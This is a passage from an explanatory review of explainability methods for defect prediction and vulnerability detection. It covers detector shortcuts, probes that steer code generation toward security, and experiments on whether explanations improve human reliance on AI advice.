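This is more specific than a risk score, but some of the advice is impractical or pointless. A team can't change how many people have already edited a file, and keeping everyone else away from it could exclude the person who would have noticed a mistake. Deleting blank lines might lower the file's score, but it wouldn't remove a bug because it doesn't change what the program does.

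### PyExplainer and repeated runs

PyExplainer, a tool for explaining predictions about commits, is meant to improve on LIME's sampling. LIME alters a commit's features at random, so some of the altered copies may look nothing like real commits. PyExplainer instead creates synthetic commits through crossover, which combines the values of existing commits, and mutation, which varies them. It runs the synthetic commits through the model and fits a small set of rules to the results. The programmer sees each rule as a bar, with a red range of values that should raise the risk and a green range that should lower it.

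According to Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues, PyExplainer produced better synthetic commits than LIME, and its explanations were more consistent and more specific to each commit. The comparison covered random forests and logistic regression. These improvements in the explanations don't show that programmers found more bugs.

In *EvaluateXAI*, Awal and Roy (2024) were more critical of PyExplainer and LIME. They ran both tools ten times on one commit, without changing the model. PyExplainer gave four different explanations and LIME gave two. One of PyExplainer's rules linked the risk to having fewer than 11 lines of code, and another to having more than 11. PyExplainer also sometimes gave no explanation. In wider tests on seven types of model and five datasets, PyExplainer was inconsistent in 86% of the experimental combinations and LIME in 78%.

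If developers fixed the random seed, each tool would always give the same answer, but this would only hide the problem from programmers, since a different seed could have produced different advice.

### Explanations that change with the model or method

Shin and colleagues studied what happens to an explanation when the model changes. They tested LIME and BreakDown, a method that adds features one after another and records how the prediction changes. Unlike Shapley values, BreakDown's scores don't average over every possible order. The researchers trained pairs of models that differed in one respect, took files that both models flagged, and compared the top ten features in the explanations. These are the average shares of features that the two lists had in common:

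| Difference between the two models | LIME | BreakDown |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the training data was rebalanced between buggy and clean files | 61% | 71% |
| Type of model | 56% | 64% |
| Release used for training | 52% | 59% |
| Project used for training | 48% | 51% |

Chance could explain part of these overlaps. If there were 25 features to choose from, two random lists of ten would share 40% of their features on average.

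Shin and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods are unreliable. That doesn't follow from these results alone, because faithful explanations should differ when the models rely on different features, as in the earlier example of nested code and long functions. The results are more worrying for a programmer who wants to know what to change in the file.

The researchers also picked 90 files that a model had correctly flagged and compared the explanations with the bug reports and fixes. None of the explanations matched the cause of the bug. For example, one file had a wrong variable and a wrong condition, but its explanation listed features such as the number of commits. Even a perfect explanation of this model couldn't have identified the wrong variable, because the model's inputs were summary statistics about the file. To help programmers find such mistakes, a model would need to use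 the code itself.

Explanation methods also disagree about the same prediction. Roy, Laberge and colleagues (2022) studied these conflicts for defect prediction in *Why Don't XAI Techniques Agree?*. In *XMENTOR*, Roy, Roy and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, SHAP and BreakDown on data from Java projects. The methods disagreed much more often about how to rank the features by importance than about whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. SHAP and BreakDown agreed most, perhaps because both produce scores that add up to the prediction. Programmers should therefore be especially wary of claims that one feature mattered more than another.

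### Would following the advice prevent bugs?

The advice works only if the recommended change makes the code less likely to contain a bug. Researchers have mostly tested whether the change lowers the model's score, which is easier to test.

Awal and Roy simulated following an explanation's advice by moving each feature one standard deviation past the threshold in the explanation, in the recommended direction. On data from mobile apps, following PyExplainer's advice reversed well under 20% of the model's correct predictions, except when the model was a logistic regression. Following LIME's advice reversed under 29%, except when the model was a decision tree. Moving the features two or three standard deviations didn't reliably help.

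Sometimes the risk score even moved in the opposite direction from what the explanation implied. The commit in the repeated runs had a risk score of 77%. According to one explanation, raising its lines of code from 11 to 21 should have lowered the risk, but the risk stayed the same. Reducing the lines to 1 should have raised the risk, but lowered it to 68%.

The advice reversed wrong predictions much more often than correct ones, in 61% to 88% of cases for PyExplainer and 63% to 82% for LIME. This may be because wrong predictions tend to lie closer to the model's threshold, so a small change is enough to reverse them.

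Awal and Roy set a high standard, since they treat any result below 100% as unreliable. Their simulation also changes features without checking whether a programmer could make those changes to real code. Even a tool that met their standard would only show programmers how to change the model's prediction, which they might do by deleting blank lines, without fixing any bug.

Evidence from outside software suggests that explanations are a poor guide to causes. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), which examines how business researchers use SHAP and LIME, found that neither method reliably recovers the direction or relative strength of features' true effects, even when the model is accurate. The explanations were more likely to be right when many similarly accurate models had similar explanations. Before reorganising their code, teams can easily check for this by training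 several models and ignoring advice that appears for only one of them. Shin and colleagues' explanations varied so much between models that a lot of advice would probably fail this check.

Advice that passes this check could still be wrong, because all the models learn from the same records. Settling whether it is right would take a randomised experiment, like the one with nested code, and none of the studies described here included one.

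### What practitioners prefer

Researchers have more often asked programmers which explanations they like. Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and Grundy surveyed 50 software practitioners about several ways of explaining defect predictions. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues report that LIME was the favourite, and that more than 66% agreed its explanations were useful, insightful and of good quality.

Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues say the runner-up was ANOVA, a statistical method that measures how much each feature improves the model as a whole, while Shin and colleagues say it was BreakDown, which explains a single prediction. It is therefore hard to tell from these accounts whether the practitioners mainly wanted explanations of single predictions.

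Roy and colleagues asked about XMENTOR, a tool they had built to resolve disagreements between explanation methods. It is an add-on for a popular code editor that combines the outputs of LIME, SHAP and BreakDown into one short list. It first looks for features that the methods rank and score the same way. If it finds too few, it loosens its rules and accepts majority agreement.

The study had 42 participants, including 16 academics and 14 software engineers. Of the 37 who installed the tool, 32 chose the combined list as their default view, 34 agreed that it increased their trust, and 33 said they would definitely recommend it.

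Programmers are good judges of whether a list is easy to read, and a single list is easier to read than three conflicting ones. But they can't tell from the list whether it matches the model. XMENTOR may make a mismatch harder to notice, because its combined list can leave out real disagreements between the methods. In the paper's worked example, two of the three methods scored one of the final five features as having no effect. LIME and BreakDown scored another as lowering the risk, while SHAP scored it as raising the risk.

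Roy and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade the explanations from 1 to 5. The combined list scored 3.68 for relevance and 3.75 for clarity, while SHAP scored 3.65 and 3.81. These differences are too small to mean much. In its comments, which were more informative, GPT-5 repeatedly noted that none of the explanations showed developers what to do next.

The survey and the XMENTOR study both measured opinions. Participants didn't have to find bugs with and without the explanations, so neither study shows that the explanation people preferred would have helped them most.

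### What the field counts as improvement

This reliance on opinions and examples is common. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on explainable AI for software engineering, 11 of them about defect prediction. Twenty gave improvement as a purpose, but they meant different things by it. Some treated the explanation itself as the improvement, because other models didn't offer one. Others used explanations to make predictions more precise, for example by identifying the risky lines within risky files.

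The figure of 20 therefore reflects what researchers hoped to achieve, not 20 successes. Many of the papers displayed their explanations without evaluating them. Those that did evaluate them often invented their own measures, such as the share of explanations that were unique or the average length of the rules, which makes their results hard to compare. Awal and Roy's tests improve on this because a tool can fail them, but they still measure the model's response instead of the programmer's.

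Some of the more promising examples in the review concern text. One team trained a neural network to recognise valid bug reports, traced its predictions back to phrases in the reports, and read those phrases to identify patterns typical of valid reports. Another team used a similar method on code comments in which programmers admit to leaving work unfinished or taking a shortcut. The method recovered most of the patterns people had already identified and found others with a more varied vocabulary. People can compare phrases like these with their own knowledge much more easily than they can judge whether 29 lines of declarations is too many.

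Explanations of text may still be better for reports that describe bugs than for other reports. *Studying the explanations for the automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues* (2022) set out to test this with LIME and SHAP on correct predictions. A report about a bug may mention a crash or an error message, which an explanation can highlight. A model may classify a report as a non-bug simply because it contains no such signs, which leaves nothing to highlight.

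## What do explanations reveal about neural models of code?

Neural models of code take the program text as input, so their explanations can point to a misused variable. Most of the defect predictors in the last section worked from summary statistics, so their explanations couldn't do this. Many code models are vulnerability detectors, which estimate whether a function, usually in C or C++, contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Explanations of these models are unusually easy to test, because researchers can edit a program, recompile it and check whether the flaw is still there.

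### Shrinking a program until the verdict changes

This C function contains an unsafe copy:

```c
void save(char *input) {
    char name[8];
    int count = 0;
    count = count + 1;
    strcpy(name, input);
    printf("%s %d", name, count);
}
```

The function `strcpy` copies characters up to and including the zero byte that ends the string, without checking that they fit. The array `name` holds eight bytes, so an input of more than seven characters causes a buffer overflow, overwriting the memory next to the array.

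Suppose a detector correctly flags the function. Program reduction finds a small part of it that is enough to produce the same verdict:

1. Delete part of the program.
2. Check that the rest still compiles, then run the detector on it.
3. If the verdict is still "vulnerable", continue with the shorter program. If not, put the part back and try another.
4. When no large part can go, try smaller ones, down to single tokens. Stop when any further deletion would break the program or change the verdict.

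For one detector, the body of the function might shrink to `char name[8]; strcpy(name, input);`, which still contains the flaw. For another, it might shrink to `char name[8];`. An unused array can't overflow, so the second detector still flags the function after the flaw is gone.

This doesn't prove that the second detector ignores unsafe copies, since it might flag any function that has either an unsafe copy or a small array.

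Deleting tokens blindly is also wasteful. Rabin, Hussain and Alipour (2022) found in *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* that only about 10% of the shortened versions produced this way were valid programs. Their alternative uses the language's grammar to delete whole branches of the program's structure, so every version is valid. It removed 20% more tokens on average in half the time. They tested it on models that predict a method's name from its body, such as "swap" for code that exchanges two values. Altering the tokens that remained caused wrong predictions for up to 65% of the programs.

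### Near-perfect scores without the flaw

*Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (Suneja, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) used program reduction to test three neural networks that detect vulnerabilities. One treated code as a picture, one as a sequence of tokens and one as a graph. After each reduction, the team used Infer, a tool that analyses code without running it, to check whether the original flaw remained and whether the deletions had added a new one.

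They compared ordinary recall, the share of flaws a detector catches, with a stricter measure:

signal-aware recall = flaws caught that are still in the reduced program / all flaws.

These are the percentages for the graph network. The F1 score combines recall with the share of flags that are right.

| Dataset | F1 | Recall | Signal-aware recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI: generated programs with buffer overflows | 99.6 | 99.7 | 62.7 |
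| Juliet: artificial test cases for many flaws | 99.4 | 99.9 | 76.8 |
| GitHub: functions from five real projects | 64.2 | 69.8 | 60.8 |

On s-bAbI, the network caught almost every overflow but didn't rely on the overflow in more than a third of cases. The gap was much smaller on real code from GitHub, where the network was also much less accurate. Artificial programs follow templates, and a network can score well by learning the templates' quirks. But the GitHub result may make the network look better than it is, because about 13% of the flaws it caught there were in functions that the procedure couldn't shorten at all, usually because the shorter versions didn't compile.

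A graph network with an F1 score of 99 also changed its verdict after trivial edits. It correctly flagged this code, which writes to position 78 of a 69-byte array:

```c
int a = 99;
int b = 57;
char arr[69];
if (b < a) { b = 78; }
arr[b] = 'X';
```

When the team shortened `b < a` to `b`, the network no longer flagged the overflow. The edit doesn't affect the overflow, because C treats any nonzero number as true, so `b` still becomes 78. In a similar program, adding a harmless assignment after the overflow also stopped the network from flagging it.

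Reduced programs can be strange, which slightly weakens the evidence. In one Juliet example, reduction removed the overflow but introduced an endless empty loop. A detector's output on such code may not show how it classifies ordinary functions. The trivial edits avoid this problem because they leave the code looking normal.

### Variable names as a shortcut

Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, suspected that detectors rely on names. One detector gave a function labelled as leaking memory a 95% probability of being vulnerable. When the team renamed the variables `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`, which didn't change what the function did, the probability fell to 23%.

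Random renaming hardly affected the detectors' scores. The team had to give vulnerable functions names that were common only in harmless training code, and vice versa. They also inserted calls to functions typical of the other class, in places where the program would never run them. These are the F1 scores, from 0 to 1, for a detector called UniXcoder on two collections of real code:

| Change to the test functions | Devign | Big-Vul |
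|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Random names | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Names typical of the other class | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Calls typical of the other class | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Both names and calls | 0.22 | 0.05 |

A tester who tried only random names would have wrongly concluded that names were no problem.

The proposed repair, CausalVul, tries to estimate what the detector would predict if names carried no information about vulnerability:

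P(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *m*) × P(*m*).

Here *x* is the function, *y* is the verdict, and *m* stands for features such as names. During training, the network receives a full representation of one function and a shallow representation, *m*, of another function with the same label and similar names. This is meant to teach it to take the names from *m*. To make a prediction, the system combines the new function with *m* from each of 40 random training functions and averages the results, so that the influence of the names cancels out.

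On unaltered code, the best version of the repair raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.05 on Devign and 0.02 to 0.03 on Big-Vul. With misleading calls inserted, UniXcoder's F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.57 on Devign. But with both alterations on Big-Vul, F1 for the three detectors tested rose only from 0.05–0.07 to 0.07–0.10. The paper correctly reports this as an improvement of up to 100%, but the detectors still hardly work. Some versions of the repair made a detector worse.

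### Which lines and features do newer detectors use?

The 2025 framework from Das and colleagues tests whether detectors have learned the features that make code vulnerable. It has a rule defining each of ten kinds of flaw. One such flaw is copying *n* bytes into a buffer with room for fewer than *n*. The framework then edits the code in ways that either keep the flaw, such as shortening the buffer further, or remove it, such as enlarging the buffer to *n* bytes. The detector's verdict should stay the same after the first kind of edit and change after the second.

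Only about 2% of the edits that kept a flaw changed the verdict. A detector can appear robust on this measure by never changing its verdict. One of the five detectors, LineVul, output "vulnerable" after every edit, including all those that removed the flaw.

The study also found that inserting `if(0==1) return;`, a line that never has any effect, lowered the recall of two graph-based detectors by 29 and 21 percentage points. The training data included 326 files in which a flaw was "repaired" by adding an impossible condition such as `if(5!=5)`. The detectors had probably learned from these files a shortcut of treating impossible conditions as a sign of safe code.

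In October 2025, Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, took a different approach and measured whether attributions highlight the vulnerable lines. They scaled each line's relevance *r* to between 0 and 1, set *g* to 1 for vulnerable lines and 0 for the rest, and calculated

detection alignment = Σ min(*r*, *g*) / Σ max(*r*, *g*).

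Two detectors with F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.93 had alignment scores of only about 0.08 to 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match, whichever of four attribution methods the team used. The team concludes that non-vulnerable lines drive most of the correct predictions.

The editing experiments make that conclusion plausible, but this measure is weak evidence for it. Suppose a function has 20 lines, one of them vulnerable. An attribution that gave the vulnerable line 1 and every other line 0.3 would pick out the right line, but its alignment would be only 1/6.7, or about 0.15. An uninformative attribution that gave every line 0.5 would score about 0.05. The reported scores therefore need a baseline. The detectors also read only the first 510 tokens of each function, and 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions were longer, so some vulnerable lines may have been cut off.

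It is easy to read too much into an attribution. In one example, a detector gave high relevance to a `memcpy` call when the flaw was in a `strcpy`. Pintore and colleagues suggest that the detector had learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability, because it appears in 766 of the vulnerable training functions and `strcpy` in only 36. Supporting this explanation would also require knowing how often `memcpy` appears in the harmless functions.

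### Have language models solved the problem?

The detectors above are small by current standards, but larger language models have some of the same weaknesses. *SoK* (2025) tested six of these larger models and an older detector, and found that superficial changes to the wording of code could mislead them all. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that language models rarely judge both a vulnerable function and its patched version correctly.

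Further training on vulnerability data doesn't necessarily teach a model to recognise vulnerabilities. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, trained five language models to detect vulnerabilities. The models scored well when the harmless examples were unrelated functions, but often flagged patched versions of vulnerable functions. An unrelated function differs from a vulnerable one in many ways, while a patched version may differ by a single added check, so only the comparison with patched versions shows whether a model has recognised the flaw.

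Language models can also give a wrong reason for a correct verdict. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, tested ten models on 114 real vulnerabilities and their patches. They had GPT-5 compare each model's stated cause with the known one, and human experts agreed with GPT-5's judgments about 95% of the time. The models gave a wrong reason for 30.3% of their correct verdicts.

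In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function in which `strncpy` could read beyond the end of a buffer. But its explanation attributed the problem to a different command, `sprintf`, and described using `strncpy` as good practice. A programmer who followed this explanation would probably have changed the `sprintf` and left the vulnerability in place.

This study measured whether the models' stated reasons were correct, not whether they were faithful to how the models reached their answers. A model could respond to the right line and describe it badly, or rely on a shortcut and give a textbook reason. The models tested, from GPT-3.5 to Grok 4, are also well behind current ones. Lbath and Amini (2026) write in *REVA* that agents have recently become able to find real vulnerabilities by running analysis tools, exploring the surrounding code and testing hypotheses. An agent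 that tests its hypothesis relies less on its first impression of the wording.

### Does the diagnosis lead to better detectors?

One response to these failures is to train models on correct reasons. Huang and colleagues found that training on written reasoning reduced false alarms on patched code, but the models also missed more vulnerabilities. Lu and colleagues trained a small model to write its reasoning as linked steps, and rewarded it for a complete chain and a correct conclusion. On their combined measure of verdicts and reasons, it scored 13.3% higher on average than models trained in other ways, and it raised about 25% fewer false alarms. They credit both the structured reasoning and the specially prepared data, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

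Another response is to change the training data so that the shortcut no longer works. In *VISION*, Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025) did this for one type of vulnerability, the failure to check input properly. They started with 14,473 harmless functions and 471 vulnerable ones. They then asked GPT-4o-mini to flip each function's label with as small a change as possible, by adding a flaw to a harmless function or removing one from a vulnerable one.

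After discarding failures, they had 13,778 pairs. They trained graph networks on different mixtures of original and rewritten functions, and tested them all on the same set of complete pairs:

| Original / rewritten functions in training | Accuracy | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 51.8% | 4.5% |
| 90% / 10% | 86.7% | 74.1% |
| 60% / 40% | 97.8% | 93.7% |
| 50% / 50% | 96.0% | 95.8% |
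| 0% / 100% | 79.9% | 41.5% |

The gains are very large, but they may come from a new shortcut. GPT-4o-mini wrote the vulnerable version in 13,349 of the 13,778 pairs, so a detector that recognised only GPT-4o-mini's style could score about 97% on both measures. Some of the rewritten functions in the paper even have a comment pointing out the vulnerability, which would reveal the correct label unless the software removes comments before training.

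Egea and colleagues balanced each training mixture by repeating the rarer kinds of function. This makes a style shortcut less useful in training, but a network can memorise a few hundred repeated functions and still learn the shortcut from the rest. The clearest test for this shortcut would be to have GPT-4o-mini rewrite harmless functions without adding a flaw and count how many the detector flags.

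Explanations didn't produce the gain, whatever its true size. VISION includes an explanation tool that highlights influential statements, but it only examines the finished network, and Egea and colleagues write that it doesn't improve performance. For one vulnerable function, the tool's output suggested that the network trained only on originals relied on an irrelevant error code, while the network trained on equal shares relied on the variables involved in the flaw.

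Their measures of explanation quality did not track accuracy either. One measures how far the average attributions for harmless and vulnerable functions differ, and a larger difference is meant to be better. The most accurate network scored 0.00010, while the one trained only on originals, barely better than chance, scored 0.00061.

The editing experiments are better evidence that diagnosis is useful. They identified names and impossible conditions as shortcuts, so developers know what to remove from their data or balance across the classes. As with the image classifiers, the improvement comes from the new data or training method, and developers need a fresh test to confirm it.

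### Reading and correcting a model that writes code

Language models also write code, and their internal activity may contain information about its safety that their answers don't express. A linear probe looks for such information. It takes the list of numbers *s* that represents the code at one layer of the model, and calculates scores for "secure" and "vulnerable" from weighted sums:

scores = *Ws* + *b*.

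Researchers learn the weights *W* and *b* from labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged.

Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, compared probes with direct questions. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder a description of a type of flaw and four examples, then asked whether another piece of code had that flaw. The 7-billion-parameter version was right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, while a probe on the same model was right 79% of the time. The 14-billion-parameter version was right 40% of the time, partly because many of its answers didn't follow the required format, while a probe on it was right 82% of the time.

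The comparison favours the probe, which learned from about 50 to 150 labelled examples for each type of flaw. It still shows that the model's internal state contains relevant information, but not that the model uses this information when it writes code.

Results are more modest on harder data. Lbath and Amini's probe, published in October 2026, classifies single functions from 651 real projects, using some information about the surrounding program. On GLM-5.3-Flash, it was right 60.0% of the time, about the same as an agent-based detector that used the same model. The probe took about a second, while the detector took minutes. The model's answers when prompted directly were close to chance.

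The probe judged both the vulnerable and harmless versions correctly in 22.3% of pairs and got both wrong in 2.3%. In the other three quarters, it gave both versions the same verdict. When its verdicts differed, they were right about nine times in ten. Lbath and Amini also cite 2026 studies in which probes predict whether the code a model generates will be incorrect or insecure.

Yu and colleagues went on to test whether changing the internal state changes the code. Their simplest correction is the difference between the average states for secure and vulnerable examples:

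Δ*s* = average(*s* for secure code) − average(*s* for vulnerable code).

As the model writes, the system runs a probe for each of nine types of flaw before every token. If a probe detects a risk, the system adds the matching correction:

*s* ← *s* + α(*t*) × Δ*s*.

The factor α(*t*) shrinks as more tokens appear, because repeated corrections would otherwise build up and spoil the code. Without this factor, one method produced slightly more secure programs, but the model's score on a standard set of programming tasks fell from 82.0% to 69.6%.

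For the 7-billion model, the share of generated programs in which a security analyser found none of the main flaws rose from 76.8% to as much as 85.7%, and the score on the programming tasks rose from 79.9% to as much as 82.0%. The paper's headline combines these two gains, but they come from different ways of calculating the correction. The method that was best for security raised the programming score only to 81.2%. Security hardly improved in the other two models, rising from 83.8% to at most 85.0% in the 3-billion version and from 87.8% to at most 88.5% in the 14-billion version.

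Changing the model's behaviour is stronger evidence than reading its internal state, but reversing the corrections doesn't always reverse their effect on security. When Yu and colleagues reversed them to make the 7-billion-parameter model's code less secure, two of the four methods made it slightly more secure instead. The researchers suspect that the reversed corrections for different flaws partly cancelled out.

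### Testing and proving the code itself

A programmer who can check code directly may not care how a detector or a code-writing model works. For example, calling `save("Alexandra")` writes ten bytes, including the zero byte, into an eight-byte array. A tool that monitors memory will report the overflow, which shows the programmer that the flaw is real and how to trigger it. This explains the flaw better than any attribution, although it explains the code rather than the model.

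A test covers only the inputs someone tries, while a proof can cover all of them. Suppose the programmer changes the copy to

```c
if (strlen(input) < 8) strcpy(name, input);
```

The copy runs only if strlen(input) is at most 7, and it writes strlen(input) + 1 bytes, so it never writes more than 8. A proof checker can verify each step of such an argument, whether a person or a language model wrote it, and even if no one understands how the model found it.

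Proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude first found and patched bugs that made the property false.

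Proof is a serious alternative to explanation. Krishnan objects that people who ask for interpretability often want something they could check directly, and this objection applies well to models of code. Someone who wants to know whether a library is free of a certain kind of memory error should prefer a proof to a detector's verdict, however well explained.

But a proof establishes only the statement that someone chose to prove. For example, a proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error if it runs as a single thread and its input is below a set size. That proof wouldn't cover larger inputs or show that the program checks passwords correctly. People still have to decide which properties matter, and an explanation of what the code is meant to do can help them notice one they have left out.

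Detectors also remain useful for code that nobody has proved anything about, because they can help decide what to check first. Lbath and Amini plan to have their probe screen each new function as a coding agent writes it, and to send only the risky ones to a slower agent or a check that tries to prove the vulnerability is real. That check would catch false alarms, but flaws that the probe missed would never reach it. The probe's developers would therefore still need to know whether it relies on something like variable names. They could find out by renaming the variables in functions with known flaws and counting how many the probe stops flagging.

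## Do explanations improve people's decisions, or only raise their trust?

A programmer who gets a warning from a vulnerability detector has to decide whether to act on it. An explanation might help the programmer tell real flaws from false alarms, or it might make every warning more convincing. Asking programmers how much they trust the detector won't show which has happened.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

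Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, and in most experiments it means how often people follow a tool's advice. A person can distrust a tool and still follow its advice because they don't have time to check it. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found little agreement on how to measure it. The older approach uses only people's final decisions. In a newer one, people decide before they see the advice, and researchers then count how often those who were wrong at first switch when the advice is right, and how often those who were right at first keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Recording the first answer makes this approach more informative,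 because someone who was already right can agree with the advice without relying on it.

Suppose a reviewer makes yes-or-no decisions about whether to block a commit, and a tool gives advice that is right 80% of the time. With only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right one. The reviewer's accuracy is therefore

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*),

where *p* is the share of advice that is right (here 0.8), *a* is the share of right advice that the reviewer follows, and *b* is the share of wrong advice that the reviewer follows.

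| What the reviewer does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Follows 70% of all advice, right or wrong | 62% |
| Follows 90% of all advice, right or wrong | 74% |
| Follows all advice | 80% |
| Follows 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice | 82% |

When reviewers follow advice without judging it, following 90% instead of 70% raises their accuracy by 12 points, so an explanation that only increased trust could look like a real improvement. But a reviewer who follows all of the advice is only as accurate as the tool, and blind trust can never do better than that. The last reviewer is more accurate than the tool while following 82% of its advice, whereas someone who followed 82% without distinguishing correct advice from incorrect would be right only 69% of the time.

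If a tool is right with probability *p*, a reviewer can beat it only by being more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. For a tool that is right 80% of the time, that ratio must exceed four, and the last reviewer's is five. For a tool that is right 95% of the time, it must exceed 19, so a more accurate tool is harder for a person to improve on.

Both too much and too little trust can lead to mistakes. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors each diagnose 30 patients from descriptions, with advice from a simulated AI system, and rate their trust in it after every case. When their trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the system's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. An explanation that raised every doctor's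 trust would have prevented some mistakes and caused others.

### Do explanations raise trust?

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.194 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. Two statistical models in the paper gave similar values, 0.196 and 0.204. A correlation of this size means that explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The abstract calls the correlation moderate, but it is weak on the paper's own scale.

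How Atf and Lewis chose the 90 studies matters more. They searched for computer science papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust", and found 1,305 records. They dropped studies that did not report the main statistics, such as sample sizes, averages and correlations. This rule could inflate the result if researchers who found no relationship were less likely to report full statistics.

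The rule is also hard to reconcile with the studies that remained. Atf and Lewis count 30 of the 90 as measuring trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, which don't normally yield a correlation, and they don't explain how they got one from these studies. In another breakdown, they list 17 studies under data governance and ethics, where it isn't obvious what "more explainable" would mean. The results also varied between studies far more than chance would produce. The figure of about 0.2 is therefore a rough indication that explanations and trust tend to go together, and it doesn't show whether the systems deserved the trust.

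### Do explanations improve accuracy?

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 studies, drawn from 27 papers, that measured how many decisions people got right. In every study, people chose between set options, and each person received only one kind of support, so they could not carry over what they had learned from another kind.

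Haag expressed each result as an effect size, the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread between individuals. People who received advice with explanations were clearly more accurate than people who received no advice, with an effect of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76; about 4,600 participants). But they were only slightly more accurate than people who received the same kind of advice without explanations, with an effect of 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16; about 7,700 participants). If individuals' scores typically varied by 15 percentage points, the gains would be about 8 points and a little over 1 point.

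So most of the benefit seems to come from the advice. Haag also checked whether the small extra effect depended on the quality of the study or the type of explanation:

| Studies comparing explained with unexplained advice | Effect of adding explanations |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |
| Attributions | 0.11 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 |
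| Counterfactuals | −0.02 |

Typical concerns were that researchers didn't describe how they assigned people to groups, or that they left out participants after the experiment had started. Explanations seemed to help more in weaker studies. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the effect was not significantly different from zero. The interval ran from −0.04 to 0.14, which is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one. The differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance.

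Haag measured overall accuracy, so an explanation that made people follow both more right advice and more wrong advice could appear to have no effect. The analysis also doesn't cover speed, long-term learning, developers who use explanations to debug a model, or studies in which people saw the explanation only after deciding. Most of the experiments tested post-hoc explanations, so the results don't show whether people make better decisions with readable models.

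### More confidence without more accuracy

Showing people an AI's advice and its explanation at separate times reveals how an explanation can affect people without helping them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a grid of shapes. For each puzzle, they chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was either a paragraph written by a language model or a heat map of the parts of the image that most affected the AI's answer.

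| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but they became more confident only after they read the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy. When the AI's answer was wrong, they were right about 34% of the time both before and after reading the explanation, so it didn't help them spot bad advice.

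With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. People might also be reluctant to change an answer a second time. Cohen and colleagues avoided the second problem in a larger experiment by showing 100 students, in five groups, all their information at once. Students without advice got 24.6% of the puzzles right, while the four groups with advice got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probabilities for each option made no significant difference. The AI was right on 60% of these puzzles, so no group did appreciably better than someone who copied its answers.

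Cohen and colleagues cite *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, a 2021 study by Bansal and co-authors, as part of the evidence that people working with an AI system often fail to outperform whichever of the two does better alone. Bansal and co-authors also found that explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice, whether or not it was right.

### Persuasion by written explanations

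Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these reasons affect readers. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water, along with answers from an imaginary language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of supporting details, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

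The first two columns of numbers show how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last combines them into overall accuracy.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

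Explanations made people more confident and more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. People often agreed with wrong answers even without an explanation because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had gotten wrong in a pilot.

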